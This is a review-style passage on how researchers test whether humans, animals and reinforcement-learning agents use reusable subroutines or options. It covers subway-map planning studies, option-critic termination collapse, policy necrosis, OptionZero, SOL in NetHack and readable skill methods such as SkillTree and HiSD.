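The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move pieces between three posts under rules about which piece may sit on which. The best hierarchy divides the puzzle's states into three regions, one for each position of the largest piece. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Of thirty-five participants, seventeen mostly took the route with one crossing, seven mostly took the other, and eleven had no clear preference. But crossing a boundary means moving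 the largest piece, which is also the most restricted, so someone who merely disliked moving that piece would also choose the route with one crossing.

### The same map with different tasks

In these experiments, the best hierarchy always matched the shape of the map. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, separated the two by using a map with no bottleneck and varying only the trips people made on it.

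The map was a ring of ten subway stations, numbered here 1 to 10. Eighty-seven people each made 80 training trips. A quarter of the trips went from 1 to 3, a quarter from 4 to 6, a quarter from 10 to 7, and the rest were random. People who group stations that belong to the same trip should form three groups: 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. The test was a trip from 6 to 1, five moves in either direction. Going through station 5 crosses one boundary between groups, and going through station 7 crosses two. A flat planner would choose each direction equally often, but 58 of the 87 people set off towards station 5.

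Participants had practised going from station 4 to station 6 but were tested in the opposite direction, so they couldn't have been replaying a learned sequence of key presses. A learner that only tracked which stations had been rewarded would have gone towards station 7, the end point of a practised trip.

Later versions removed a station from the ring, so that the route through 5 became the longer one, or showed the whole map throughout. In one version, the groups came from rewards. Neighbouring stations (now "gold mines") gave the same number of points, and the practice trips favoured no particular grouping.

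| Source of the groups | Map | Route with fewer boundaries | People who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice trips | Hidden | Equally short | 58 of 87 (67%) |
| Practice trips | Hidden | Longer | 53 of 78 (68%) |
| Practice trips | Visible | Equally short | 51 of 77 (66%) |
| Practice trips | Visible | Longer | 52 of 119 (44%) |
| Rewards | Visible | Equally short | 102 of 174 (59%) |

The comparison groups show that practice did affect people's choice of route in the fourth row, although the result looks like a failure. Among people who had made only random trips, about a quarter took the longer route (21 of 90 in one group and 22 of 88 in another). Practice on the misleading trips raised this to 44 per cent, even though people could see the whole map. Subroutines suited to one set of tasks can therefore make people worse at another, much as the corner subroutines did for simulated agents.

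The reward result is a problem for any theory in which people simply find the best hierarchy for their tasks. Participants who had to get from one station to another preferred the route that crossed fewer reward boundaries, even though the points at the stations in between made no difference to that task. Tomov and colleagues explain this by supposing that people treat the environment as having hidden groups and take similar rewards as a clue to which places belong together. An analyst who worked out a person's subroutines from the tasks alone would miss groups formed this way.

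In the first experiment, the experimenters analysed only one choice per person and cut it off after the first key press. The results show a group tendency that a third of the participants went against, so they cannot be used to identify a particular person's subroutines.

More than one mechanism could also explain the choices. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have planned hierarchically, since a simple preference for staying within the current group would also lead them to station 5. They also consider a flat account, in which people learn associations between stations and treat weakly associated ones as further apart. They say this account could reproduce the results of their first five experiments, but not those of the experiment with rewards or some of the earlier results of Solway and colleagues.

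### Old subroutines in new contexts

The evidence that people store a subroutine as a unit is stronger if they also use it where it doesn't belong and make the errors it predicts. *Credit assignment in hierarchical option transfer* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2022) looked for such errors, using a task that Xia and Collins had designed earlier to show that people combine learned options in unfamiliar contexts.

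On each trial, a shape appeared and the participant tried keys from a set of four until one worked. A second shape followed, and its correct key depended on both the earlier choice and the rules of the current block. Participants learned two complete sets of rules in separate blocks. They then encountered a third set that partly matched and partly contradicted the first, before returning to the old sets.

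By the end of training, people needed about 1.32 presses to find the second key, compared with 2.5 if they guessed. Under the third set of rules, they needed 0.30 more presses than their baseline over the first ten trials, which suggests they were applying what they had learned from the first set. When the old rules came back, they performed no worse than before. If they had been updating a single set of associations, learning the third set of rules would have made them worse at the first. Li and colleagues conclude that people built new options and left the old ones intact. It made no difference whether the third set contradicted the first in two places or in four.

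In a later test, participants who met the third set of rules again did no better than those who met a different, unfamiliar set. Li and colleagues suggest that people had not consolidated the new options enough to reuse them. So far, then, there is evidence that people reuse the old rules when they recur, but not that they reuse the supposed new options. Even the old rules may not be units that can be recombined with others, because a person who kept a separate table of responses for each block would also protect them.

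The conclusions apply to people who learned the task well, since the analysis kept only 228 of the 412 participants. The accompanying computer model of option learning gives them only limited support. The researchers set its nine parameters by hand because they could not fit them to the data, and the model predicted a difference between the two groups on the later test that participants did not show.

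### Reuse of a pattern

All of this assumes that a reused unit contains the same actions each time. In *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences*, Wu, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) found that people can also reuse a pattern whose contents change.

Participants watched a twelve-item sequence of colours and typed it back using one key per colour. For one group, every training sequence followed the pattern XYYY YYXX XXYX, but the colours used for X and Y changed from trial to trial. A second group trained on another fixed pattern, and a control group trained on random arrangements of two colours. After 40 trials, all three groups switched to two colours that had not appeared in training. On sequences with the pattern they had trained on, people's recall was 16 percentage points more accurate than the control group's.

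People who had trained on one pattern did 16 points better than the control group on that pattern, and 5 points better on the pattern they had not trained on. Wu and colleagues suggest that training had taught people to look for structure in general. If so, only about 11 of the 16 points are specific to the learned pattern. Without the second comparison, researchers would have attributed all 16 points to the learned pattern.

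In a second experiment, one position in every group of four varied among three colours and the rest of the sequence stayed fixed. This made training harder, and recall was 22 points lower than among people who practised a fixed sequence. On new sequences with the same kind of variable position, the people who had trained with variation did better, with 64 per cent correct against 58.

Wu and colleagues compared three computer models with the recall data. The first learned which colour follows which, the second also joined frequent strings into chunks, and the third could also form chunks from abstract patterns. In the transfer phase of the first experiment, the third model accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in average accuracy across trials, against 8 per cent for the chunking model and 5 per cent for the simplest one. In the second experiment, the chunking model did better than the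 abstract one during training (76 per cent against 39) but worse during transfer. Anyone using the training data alone would have chosen the wrong model of what people could reuse.

This complicates the search for recurring stretches of behaviour. Nobody in the first experiment typed the same keys in transfer as in training, so a program that searched their key presses for repeated strings would have found no link between the two. However, the task was to remember a sequence rather than reach a goal, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to subroutines like "go to the door".

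### Fixed sequences or policies that respond to the state

An option is closed-loop, meaning that its policy uses the current state to choose each action. Botvinick and Weinstein describe a rival theory by Dezfouli and Balleine, in which the units of human behaviour are simpler. In this theory, a deliberate, goal-directed process picks a goal and then triggers a habit, which is a fixed, or open-loop, sequence of actions.

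In Four Rooms, moves often go in the wrong direction, so a fixed sequence of five moves towards a door five steps away will usually miss it. A hallway option corrects for each wrong move and continues until the agent leaves the room. The two would produce identical paths if every move succeeded.

Dezfouli and Balleine's evidence comes from a task in which people make one choice, see where it leads and then make another. When people began a trial with the same first action as in a previous, rewarded trial, they tended to quickly repeat the second action as well, regardless of where the first had taken them this time. A policy that responded to the state would have taken the new situation into account.

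Ostlund and colleagues trained rats to perform sequences of actions for food, then made the food less valuable by letting them eat their fill of it. The rats immediately performed the sequence less often. This fits the idea that a goal-directed process launches the sequence as a whole, although Botvinick and Weinstein note that the finding has other interpretations.

Fixed sequences alone can't explain the human results. Participants in the subway experiment favoured a route they had practised only in reverse, and the people who learned colour patterns applied them to keys they had not used before. But neither experiment disturbed a sequence halfway through to see whether participants would correct it, so the results don't show that the units are closed-loop.

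Response times suggest that people may both store sequences of moves and divide a map into regions. In another of their experiments, Tomov and colleagues trained 127 people on the ring of stations and sorted their moves into three kinds. Moves along a practised trip in the practised direction were the fastest. Moves between the same stations in the opposite direction were slower, and moves across a boundary between groups were slower still. Participants had practised the last two kinds about equally often, so practice does not explain the difference between them. A stored sequence would produce the fastest moves, and a division of the map into regions would produce the delay at boundaries. Tomov and colleagues propose that people plan within regions and store the solutions they need most often, which then run as single units. They leave open how the stored sequences form.

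An auditor has to check the two kinds of unit differently. For a fixed sequence, which has only one list of actions, the auditor has to find out where it is safe to start and what happens if the surroundings change while it runs. A policy has a response for every state that might arise, including states that never came up in training, so a correct run from one starting point is weak evidence that it will work from others.

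### Signals and interventions in the brain

Brain recordings can sometimes distinguish these mechanisms when behaviour can't. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner expected and the one it got. A flat learner computes such errors only for the overall reward. A learner with options can also compute them for subgoals, because each option has its own measure of success. Botvinick and Weinstein cite brain-imaging studies by Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues and by Diuk and colleagues that support the presence of error signals at both levels during hierarchical tasks. These signals are better evidence of hierarchical learning than a path or a choice, because a flat learner wouldn't compute an error for a subgoal that didn't affect the final reward. They show that the brain tracks subgoals in those tasks, but not what policy it follows to reach them or whether it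 would use the same policy elsewhere.

Recordings from single cells can be matched to particular actions. Mazzucato describes an experiment in which rats put their noses into a port and could either leave early for a small reward or wait for a larger one. Groups of neurons in the secondary motor cortex moved through a series of stable firing patterns, and the start of certain patterns reliably came before certain actions. The match also held during erratic, unrewarded behaviour that the researchers had not used to establish it. A pattern that predicts an action may not cause it, so experimenters have to intervene to test whether it does.

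Several interventions have targeted the striatum, a region deep in the brain with cells that mark the start, performance and end of well-learned sequences. In one experiment, mice learned to press a left lever twice and then a right lever twice. Stimulating one striatal pathway altered a single press, while stimulating another altered the switch between the left and right levers. This is hard to explain if the sequence is a plain chain of four presses, because the move from the second press to the third would then be no different from the other moves. The result suggests a level of control above the single press.

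Lee, Bariselli and colleagues (2026), in *Motor cortex somatostatin interneurons adaptively shape the structure of action sequences*, studied a type of inhibitory cell in the motor cortex of mice. The mice first earned a reward for each lever press, then for every four presses, and finally only for four presses within a time limit, which the researchers shortened in stages from four seconds to half a second. When a single press earned a reward, the cells' response to it faded as pressing became routine. The response grew again when the mice had to produce fast sequences. Some cells were most active at the start of a sequence, while others peaked later, and later still in longer sequences.

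Lee and colleagues then silenced the cells with a drug in one set of mice and with a laser in another. The first press of a sequence switched the laser on for five seconds. Mice with silenced cells kept pressing, but they pressed more times per sequence and spread the presses out, so fewer of their sequences met the time limit. Silencing did not affect slower sequences or single presses. When the laser alternated between five minutes on and five minutes off, the extra presses appeared during the on periods and disappeared during the off periods.

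The groups were small, with five to eight mice in each, but two methods of silencing gave similar results. Silencing disrupted one kind of behaviour and spared closely related ones, so the result has some of the specificity that the intervention test requires. However, the disruption was to the timing and end of the sequence. If these cells act as a general brake on rapid pressing, silencing them would have much the same effect whether or not the mouse had stored four presses as a unit. The sequence boundaries also depend partly on the analysis, because the researchers counted a sequence as over when the mouse put its head in to collect the reward or paused for more than three seconds.

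Both mouse experiments used short sequences that the animals had practised for days or weeks, and neither included a second task where the same sequence could recur. The human experiments tested reuse in new tasks, but no experimenter directly changed a participant's subroutine to see which tasks the change affected.

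## Controlled experiments on agents trained to learn options

With artificial agents, researchers can directly change the rule for stopping an option and repeat the training as often as they like. Many of these agents have an explicit list of options, so a particular one, such as "option 3", is easy to find in the code. Researchers still need an experiment to find out whether option 3 lasts for several steps, does something the other options don't, and is useful elsewhere.

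### How option-critic learns its options

Much of the evidence concerns option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). The agent learns its options and its high-level policy together from the task reward, and the designer only has to choose the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy and termination function, written β, but no initiation sets, because every option can start in any state.

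The agent also learns value estimates, in a component called the critic. Q(s, o) is the value of running option o from state s. Q(s, o, a) is the value of taking action a there while o is running, and V(s) is the value of letting the high-level policy choose afresh. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent draws an action a from the current option's policy and observes the reward and the next state s′.
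2. It moves its estimate of Q(s, o, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of s′.
3. It changes the option's policy along the gradient of log π(a|s), scaled by Q(s, o, a), so that actions with higher values become more likely.
4. It changes the option's termination probability in s′ in proportion to −[Q(s′, o) − V(s′)].
5. It stops the option with probability β(s′). If the option stops, the high-level policy picks the next one.

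The value in step 3 covers the rest of the task, so an option has no subgoal of its own. The bracketed difference in step 4 is the option's advantage, or how much the agent gains by continuing the option instead of choosing again. A positive advantage makes the option last longer, and a negative one makes it more likely to stop.

The first results looked promising. In Four Rooms, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and option-critic agents recovered faster than two kinds of flat agent. The options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agents that doorways mattered. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to go up and the other to go down. The method is still in use. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the theorems behind steps 3 and 4 to networks that route each input to a few specialised parts.

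### Two ways the options collapse

The termination update has a flaw. When the high-level policy always picks the best option, the update can raise termination probabilities but never lower them, because no option can be worth more than the best one and so no advantage is ever positive. Suppose three options have values of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.40 in some state. V is then 0.50, and the advantages are 0, −0.02 and −0.10. The update leaves the first option's termination probability unchanged and raises the other two. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, add that noise in the value estimates can make another option look better when it isn't. If the estimates for the first two options swap order for a while, the first option's termination probability rises too, and eventually every option stops after a single step.

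Bacon and colleagues saw their options shrink during training and considered this natural, because an agent can always do without options. To counter it, they added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives the same reason why options trained only for return tend to disappear.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this margin in *When Waiting is not an Option* by supposing that choosing a new option uses resources such as computing time. They subtracted a deliberation cost η from the reward at every switch, so the termination update depends on Q(s′, o) − V(s′) + η. With η = 0.03, the three numbers in the example become 0.03, 0.01 and −0.07, so the first two options continue and the third still tends to stop. With η = 0.15, all three are positive, and whichever option starts first tends to run until the task ends. This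 is the second collapse, in which an option becomes a flat policy.

Harb and colleagues tested a deliberation cost, which penalizes switching options, on Atari games. Without this penalty, the termination probability soon rose to 100 per cent. With it, an agent playing the maze-like game Amidar kept the same option along a corridor and switched only at certain intersections. The long duration of the options is weak evidence of what the agent discovered, because the designers had penalized switching. Where the agent switched is more informative, since the penalty was the same everywhere. Even so, there is little to decide inside a corridor, and an agent without options would also change direction at intersections.

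The right switching penalty was hard to find. In the game Hero, the simpler version of the method scored 2,625 with no penalty, 20,100 with a penalty of 0.02 and 13,490 with 0.03. A second version, which also counted the penalties for future switches, scored zero in Hero with a penalty of 0.005. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with a learned one that depends on the state and the option. The designer no longer has to tune the penalty, but an auditor has another learned quantity to check.

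Harutyunyan and colleagues trained options to end in predictable places, instead of using the task reward to train termination. Their method, the termination critic, minimizes the entropy of an option's final state. An option that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that ends in any of four cells with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. The agent adjusts the termination function using a learned model of where each option is likely to end from each starting state.

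One experiment compared the termination critic with a deliberation cost in a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved among eight locations. Options trained with the termination critic mostly stopped in small regions and continued elsewhere. Those trained with a deliberation cost tended either to stop after every step or never to stop, so the cost did not reliably prevent either form of collapse.

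In a test of planning to reach randomly chosen cells, the termination critic's options did about as well as the better sets of options, while the deliberation-cost options barely improved on primitive actions. Options with random policies and random stopping rules also beat primitive actions alone, so faster planning is weak evidence that an agent has found good subroutines. A predictable end point is also weak evidence, because the training objective rewards predictability regardless of which state the option ends in. In a small test problem, the end point was usually the state that the agent visited most.

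### Separating what extra options change

Option-critic agents usually reach the goal sooner when they have more options, but that alone doesn't show that the options are useful subroutines. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, point out that adding options changes how behaviour divides up over time, gives the agent more separate policies to train, and leaves more of the decisions to the high-level policy. They set out to vary these factors separately.

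Liu and Jing ran their main experiments in Four Rooms with the goal in the east doorway, which leaves 103 cells where the agent can start. They used five versions of the grid, one where every move succeeded and four where the agent sometimes slipped to a neighbouring cell or jumped to a random one. They also used two reward schemes, one giving 1 for reaching the goal and the other giving −1 for every step. They kept option-critic's original settings but changed the stopping rule, the amount of random exploration inside options, and the number of options.

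After 1,000 training episodes, the researchers froze each agent and switched off random moves inside its options. They then calculated exactly how many steps the agent would need on average from a random starting cell, counting at most 1,000 steps. The calculation accounted for the high-level policy still picking a random option 10 per cent of the time. Because the test had no sampling error, training was the only remaining source of chance. To average that out, they trained 350 agents in each condition, using the same set of random seeds throughout.

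The results with a cost of 1 per step, averaged over the five versions of the grid, were:

| Number of options | Learned termination | Forced to stop at every step | Forced to stop at every step, with random moves in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

If an option must stop after every step, the high-level policy has to choose again each time, and the option cannot carry out behaviour that spans several steps. Going from one option to eight still improved agents with this restriction about eightfold, as it did for agents that learned when to end an option. The differences between the two conditions were within the margin of error for every number of options, so the benefit of extra options did not require them to last more than one step.

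Liu and Jing also prove that a stopping rule trained to maximise return can do little to help. If the rule and the high-level policy use the same value estimates, choosing again never has a lower estimated value than continuing, so the rule they analyse stops at every step. If the high-level policy explores but the stopping rule ignores the value of exploring, the rule can block exploration. In their example, a good option gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and otherwise nothing, while a bad option always gives 0.5. The agent tries the good option twice, and one time in sixteen it gets nothing on both tries and estimates the option's value as 0. Each time the high-level policy then wants to try the good option again, the stopping rule compares 0.5 with 0 and keeps the bad option running, so the agent never corrects its estimate. An agent that has to stop at every step eventually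 returns to the good option. They also give a case where blocking exploration helps because the exploration would be pointless.

When the only reward was at the goal, learned termination did affect performance late in training. Agents with two options needed 12 to 24 per cent fewer steps than agents forced to stop every time, while agents with eight options needed 11 to 37 per cent more. This fits the theory, since a larger set gives the high-level policy more options to explore and the stopping rule more options to block.

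### How one update can fix a choice

In the last column of the table, a single option needs 963 steps when it could need 36.5. Liu and Jing attribute this failure to how option-critic's original settings update the policy inside an option.

That policy is a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(w/τ), where w is the action's learned preference and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature turns small differences in preference into large differences in probability. The original temperature is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.25, so the update multiplies the action's advantage by 0.25/0.001 = 250.

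Suppose an option gives four moves equal probability in some cell, and the agent tries "up", which has an estimated advantage of 0.032. The update widens the gap between the score for "up" and the other scores by 250 × 0.032 = 8. The probability of "up" rises from 0.25 to e⁸/(e⁸ + 3) ≈ 0.999. With a temperature of 1, the same update would have raised it to only about 0.2515.

After that, the option can hardly learn anything else in this cell, because it tries another move only about once in a thousand visits and updates shrink as the chosen move becomes more certain. If "up" is later worse than expected by the same 0.032, the gap narrows by about 0.01 rather than 8. Value estimates contain little information early in training, so the move an option settles on is close to arbitrary. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. They count an option as necrotic in a cell when it has committed to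 a move that no optimal policy would make.

To check that this was the cause, they trained agents with the goal-only reward for 500 episodes and made two copies of each. One copy continued as before, while the other made a random move 10 per cent of the time. Both then took the same test, without random moves. With a single option, the unchanged copies needed 306.7 steps on average and the exploring copies needed 55.4. The improvement appeared in all 350 pairs.

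This is convincing evidence that lack of exploration was limiting the single option, because the copies were identical up to the split. In agents with eight options, the extra options had already made up for most of the failure, and the same change made the average slightly worse, at 60.4 steps compared with 56.4 without it.

### What eight options contributed

Liu and Jing then checked every cell to see whether the options had become better or had just failed in different places. They used the grid with the most random jumps and a penalty of 1 per step, so a move counts as correct if it shortens the path to the goal. A typical option was necrotic in 59 per cent of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But going from one option to eight reduced the share of cells where every option failed from 59 per cent to 4 per cent, and the average number of steps from 959.5 to 220.5.

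A simple calculation suggests how little the options themselves had learned. In 65 of the 103 cells, two of the four moves shorten the path, and in the other 38 only one does. If an option fixed a random move in each cell, it would be wrong half the time in the first group and three-quarters of the time in the second, or 59.2 per cent overall. With eight such options, chosen independently, all of them would be wrong in

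[65 × (1/2)⁸ + 38 × (3/4)⁸] / 103 ≈ 3.9 per cent

of cells. The measured rates match this calculation for every number of options:

| Number of options | Cells where all options fail, measured | Same, if every option had random fixed moves | Cells where the high-level policy misses a usable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 32.9% |
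| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 42.7% |

Liu and Jing compare the 3.9 per cent with the 0.594⁸, or 1.5 per cent, expected if the options failed independently, and conclude that they fail together somewhat more often than that. The difference between the two groups of cells is enough to explain the excess. In this setting, the options look like eight sets of arbitrary moves. Nearly all the useful learning happened in the high-level policy, which chose among the options cell by cell, much as a flat agent chooses among primitive actions.

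The options probably learned more with the goal-only reward, where one option needed about 307 steps instead of 963. With this reward, around 50 per cent of cells were necrotic, by a slightly different test. Again, the chance that all options failed fell steeply, from 47.5 to 3.3 per cent.

A component labelled "option" therefore need not act as a subroutine, even when adding more options greatly improves performance. Deleting half of the options from an eight-option agent would probably slow it down, but only because each deleted option supplied an alternative move in cells where the others were wrong. An auditor who saw the slowdown might wrongly conclude that the deleted options were skills. A drop in performance after a deletion does not satisfy the intervention test, which requires a specific prediction.

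Once the options explored properly, adding more of them made the agent perform worse, as the last column of the first table shows. Each option received a smaller share of the training, and the high-level policy had more options to tell apart.

These experiments don't test reuse, because each agent had only one small grid and one fixed goal. In the original option-critic experiment the goal moved, and the agents' faster recovery could still come from something reusable in their options. The original settings are extreme, but Liu and Jing had good reason to keep them because they wanted to explain results obtained with those settings. The necrosis test requires a list of the correct moves in every state, which nobody has for a large game.

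Results with neural networks were mixed. In two continuous versions of Four Rooms, agents with one option needed 977 and 970 steps with the basic policy. Adding random moves cut this to 299 and 250, and a training bonus for varied actions cut it to 207 and 156. One environment used a temperature of 0.5 throughout, so an extremely low temperature is not the only possible cause of the failure. However, these figures come from the last 100 training episodes, when the agents were still making random moves, which may have helped some of them out of dead ends. Learned termination had no consistent effect. With eight options, it reduced steps by 29 per cent in one environment and increased them by 16 per cent in the other, and neither difference was statistically clear.

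### OptionZero

More recent systems avoid some of these problems by defining options differently. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds options to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of the game and plans by searching possible futures. Each option is a fixed sequence of primitive actions. In each state, a network predicts the longest sequence whose combined probability stays above 0.5, up to a set maximum length. If the program would choose each of the next few actions with probability 0.8, the option contains three actions, because three have a combined probability of 0.512 and four have 0.41.

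On 26 Atari games, OptionZero averaged 1,054 per cent of the human level with options of up to three actions, and 1,026 per cent with options of up to six. MuZero without options averaged 923 per cent. Huang and colleagues also counted how often the program used its options, so readers can check how long those options were.

With a maximum length of three, 62 per cent of the program's choices were primitive actions and 38 per cent were options, and the average choice lasted 1.69 actions. Because options last longer, they covered about 63 per cent of all actions. With a maximum of six, the average rose only to 2.03. Each action lasts four video frames, so these numbers somewhat understate the real duration. The options clearly did not collapse to single steps, but their end points are less convincing. About half of the options had the maximum length when it was six, and about 83 per cent did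 when it was three, so most end points in the latter case may show only where the designers set the limit.

About three-quarters of the options repeated one action, such as pressing "up" three times to cross the road in Freeway. Such options are easy to read, but they are hardly skills distinct from the primitive action. The number of different options is also misleading. Breakout's four actions allow 80 sequences of two or three actions, and the program used 64 of them.

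Some options were more elaborate. In Hero, the program used four options, totalling 24 actions, to land, plant a bomb, move away from the blast and go through the gap the bomb had made. Options with more than one kind of action made up less than 5 per cent of those it used in that game, so an auditor who looked only at the most common options could miss the most important ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested planning with options separately from acting on them. They let the program use options of up to three actions in its search, but made it play one action at a time. It scored 1,008 per cent, keeping about two-thirds of the improvement over MuZero, so much of the benefit came from searching with options rather than executing them in the game. They trained a separate program for each game, so a sequence could recur within a game, but the results do not show that an option learned in one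 task helps in another.

### Scalable Option Learning

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SOL that gives each option its own reward. In NetHack, one option earns reward for increasing the score and another for regaining health. The high-level policy, trained on the task reward, picks an option and a duration of 1, 2, 4 or more steps, up to 128. A single network implements the high-level policy and all the options, and an extra input selects which one is active.

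After 30 billion steps of training on NetHack, SOL scored higher than flat agents. A flat agent trained on a mixture of the score and health rewards did no better than one trained on the score alone, and neither did a hierarchical agent trained only on the task reward. The improvement therefore required both the hierarchy and separate rewards for the options, which is consistent with the difficulties that option-critic had with the task reward alone.

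In a smaller task that shows what the options were for, the agent had to fight more zombies than it could defeat at once, and could retreat to a temple to recover. Flat agents levelled off at about five kills, while SOL kept improving. Recovery takes dozens of steps and earns no points, so an agent trained on points alone has trouble learning to wait.

Henaff and colleagues report that they did not see options shrink to single steps. They explain that if retreating for 64 steps is the best plan, the high-level policy can call the health option once for 64 steps, twice for 32 or four times for 16, and earn the same reward apart from discounting. Training includes a bonus for varied choices, which should keep all of these durations in use.

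If the durations are interchangeable, calling the health option again after 32 steps does not mark the end of a subroutine. An auditor would do better to join consecutive calls of the same option before looking for boundaries. A change from the health option to the score option would be more informative, because the agent then starts pursuing a different reward.

The evidence that the options are distinct is stronger than in option-critic. Henaff and colleagues report that the options optimised their own rewards and behaved in visibly different ways, and that the high-level policy chose among them according to the situation. Most of this distinctness came from the designers' choice of rewards, such as health and score. In another experiment, the agent learned most of its option rewards with DIAYN, which trains skills to be easy to tell apart. This agent learned the two small tasks more slowly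 but finished at about the same level. An auditor of this version would have to work out what each option does without a named reward to start from.

NetHack generates new dungeon levels for each game, and the same options have to work in all of them, which is some evidence of recurrence. SOL's design should also make its options easier to reuse, because an option's value estimate ignores what the high-level policy does after the option ends. But Henaff and colleagues trained the options and the high-level policy together for each task. An experimenter could test whether the health option is a reusable unit by freezing it, giving it to a new high-level policy in a different task, and checking whether the agent still recovers health when the new policy calls it.

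## Experiments with skills designed to be readable

The options in SOL, the NetHack system, were easy to tell apart largely because the designers gave each one a named reward. Other researchers let the agent learn what its skills do, but restrict the form of what it learns so that a person can read part of it. The methods below make different parts readable: the rule for choosing a skill, the order of the skills, and the condition for success. In all of them, a neural network still controls movement.

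### A decision tree that selects skills

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, with an answer at the end of each path. Small trees are easy to read but bad at controlling a robot arm, which needs several continuous numbers at every step. Wen, Li and colleagues, in *SkillTree*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, have the tree choose among a few learned skills instead. The method has four stages:

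1. It cuts recorded robot behaviour into segments of ten steps. A network turns each segment into a vector, and the method replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a table of 16 learned vectors (8 in one environment). Each entry is a skill.
2. A second network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the current state and the skill's vector. This network is the low-level policy.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a tree that picks a skill every ten steps. At this stage each question sends the input left or right with some probability, which lets training adjust the tree gradually.
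4. The researchers run the trained agent, keep the more successful runs, and fit an ordinary tree with firm yes-or-no questions to the choices it made.

The experiments tested the method on simulated robot arms. In the two kitchen tasks and in CALVIN, a tabletop environment, the arm had to complete four subtasks in order, such as opening a microwave and then moving a kettle. The table gives the average number of subtasks completed.

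| Method | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | CALVIN | Office | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL (continuous skills, neural selector) | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 | none |
| Plain tree trained to copy SPiRL | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 949–998 |
| SkillTree before stage 4 | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 64 |
| SkillTree after stage 4 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 64 |

The readable selector lost little performance compared with the neural one, and it did better in the office task. The comparison in the last row favors SkillTree, because its final tree learned only from the better runs, while SPiRL's selector was trained without that filter. Many of the differences are also small compared with the spread of the results.

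For the first kitchen task, a tree with only seven questions still averaged 3.03 subtasks. The tree is small enough to check which inputs it uses. Of the 60 numbers the agent observes, the last 30 are task parameters that should not affect the choice of skill, and the tree uses none of them. But its questions are harder to read than its structure. A typical question is whether object coordinate 10 is at most 0.01, and each path ends in a skill number.

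### A readable selector with opaque skills

Wen and colleagues ran each of the 16 skills on its own to find out what the skill numbers stand for, and recorded how often each skill completed each of the seven kitchen subtasks. Skills differed in which subtasks they completed, and one skill could contribute to several. This test intervenes on the skill code, but the tree normally calls a skill for ten steps at a time, in states that meet the tree's conditions. Running one skill throughout an episode therefore doesn't show what it does when the tree calls it.

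The evidence for reuse is a chart of a single successful episode, in which the tree often picks the same skill several times in a row. The chart does not show reuse across tasks. Stage 3 training also keeps adjusting the table of skill vectors, so skill 7 in one kitchen task may differ from skill 7 in the other.

In a kitchen episode of 280 steps, the tree makes 28 choices. The low-level policy outputs nine numbers per step, or 2,520 in all. Someone could trace all 28 choices through the tree and still not know why the arm knocked over the kettle. The tree doesn't use the 30 task parameters, but the low-level policy also receives the state, so the agent as a whole may still use them. The *SkillTree* preprint (2024) acknowledges that the low-level policy "still lacks explainability due to its reliance on neural networks". The conference version omits this limitation and lists others, including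 difficulty with image inputs.

Other methods have the same gap. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes hierarchical agents that label each subtask in plain language and use a neural network to carry it out. A designer can close the gap by programming the lower level instead of training it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), which uses the cooking game Overcooked, a tree chooses actions such as collecting an ingredient, and a standard search algorithm plans the moves. Users can read and change the tree, and the code beneath it can be inspected like any other code, but the agent has no learned skills to audit.

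### A grammar of skills

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSD, a method that finds skills in recorded observations without using actions or rewards. HiSD assigns every frame to one of a fixed number of skills. It groups frames that look alike and penalises giving different labels to frames close together in time. It then reduces each recording to a list of skills and compresses the lists with the Sequitur algorithm.

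Sequitur turns any repeated pair of neighbouring symbols into a new unit. Suppose one recording reads "wood, table, pickaxe" and another reads "wood, table, sword". The pair "wood, table" occurs twice, so it becomes unit A, and the recordings become "A, pickaxe" and "A, sword". Units can contain other units, which produces a tree for each recording. If the first stage mislabels a few frames as "stone" between "wood" and "table" in the second recording, the pair no longer repeats and the two trees have different structures.

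Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on Minecraft and on a simplified version of Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Each dataset had 500 recordings. A planning program produced the Craftax recordings, and a pre-trained agent produced the Minecraft ones. A separate program labelled the frames from game events such as changes in the inventory. The overlap score compares the frames HiSD assigns to a skill with the frames that have the matching label, dividing the number of frames in both sets by the number in at least one. It uses the same matching of skills to labels for every recording.

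| Task | Overlap, HiSD | Overlap, best rival | Distinct trees from the labels | Distinct trees from HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone, any order | 58% | 74% | 9 | 9 |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 65% | 40% | 1 | 36 |
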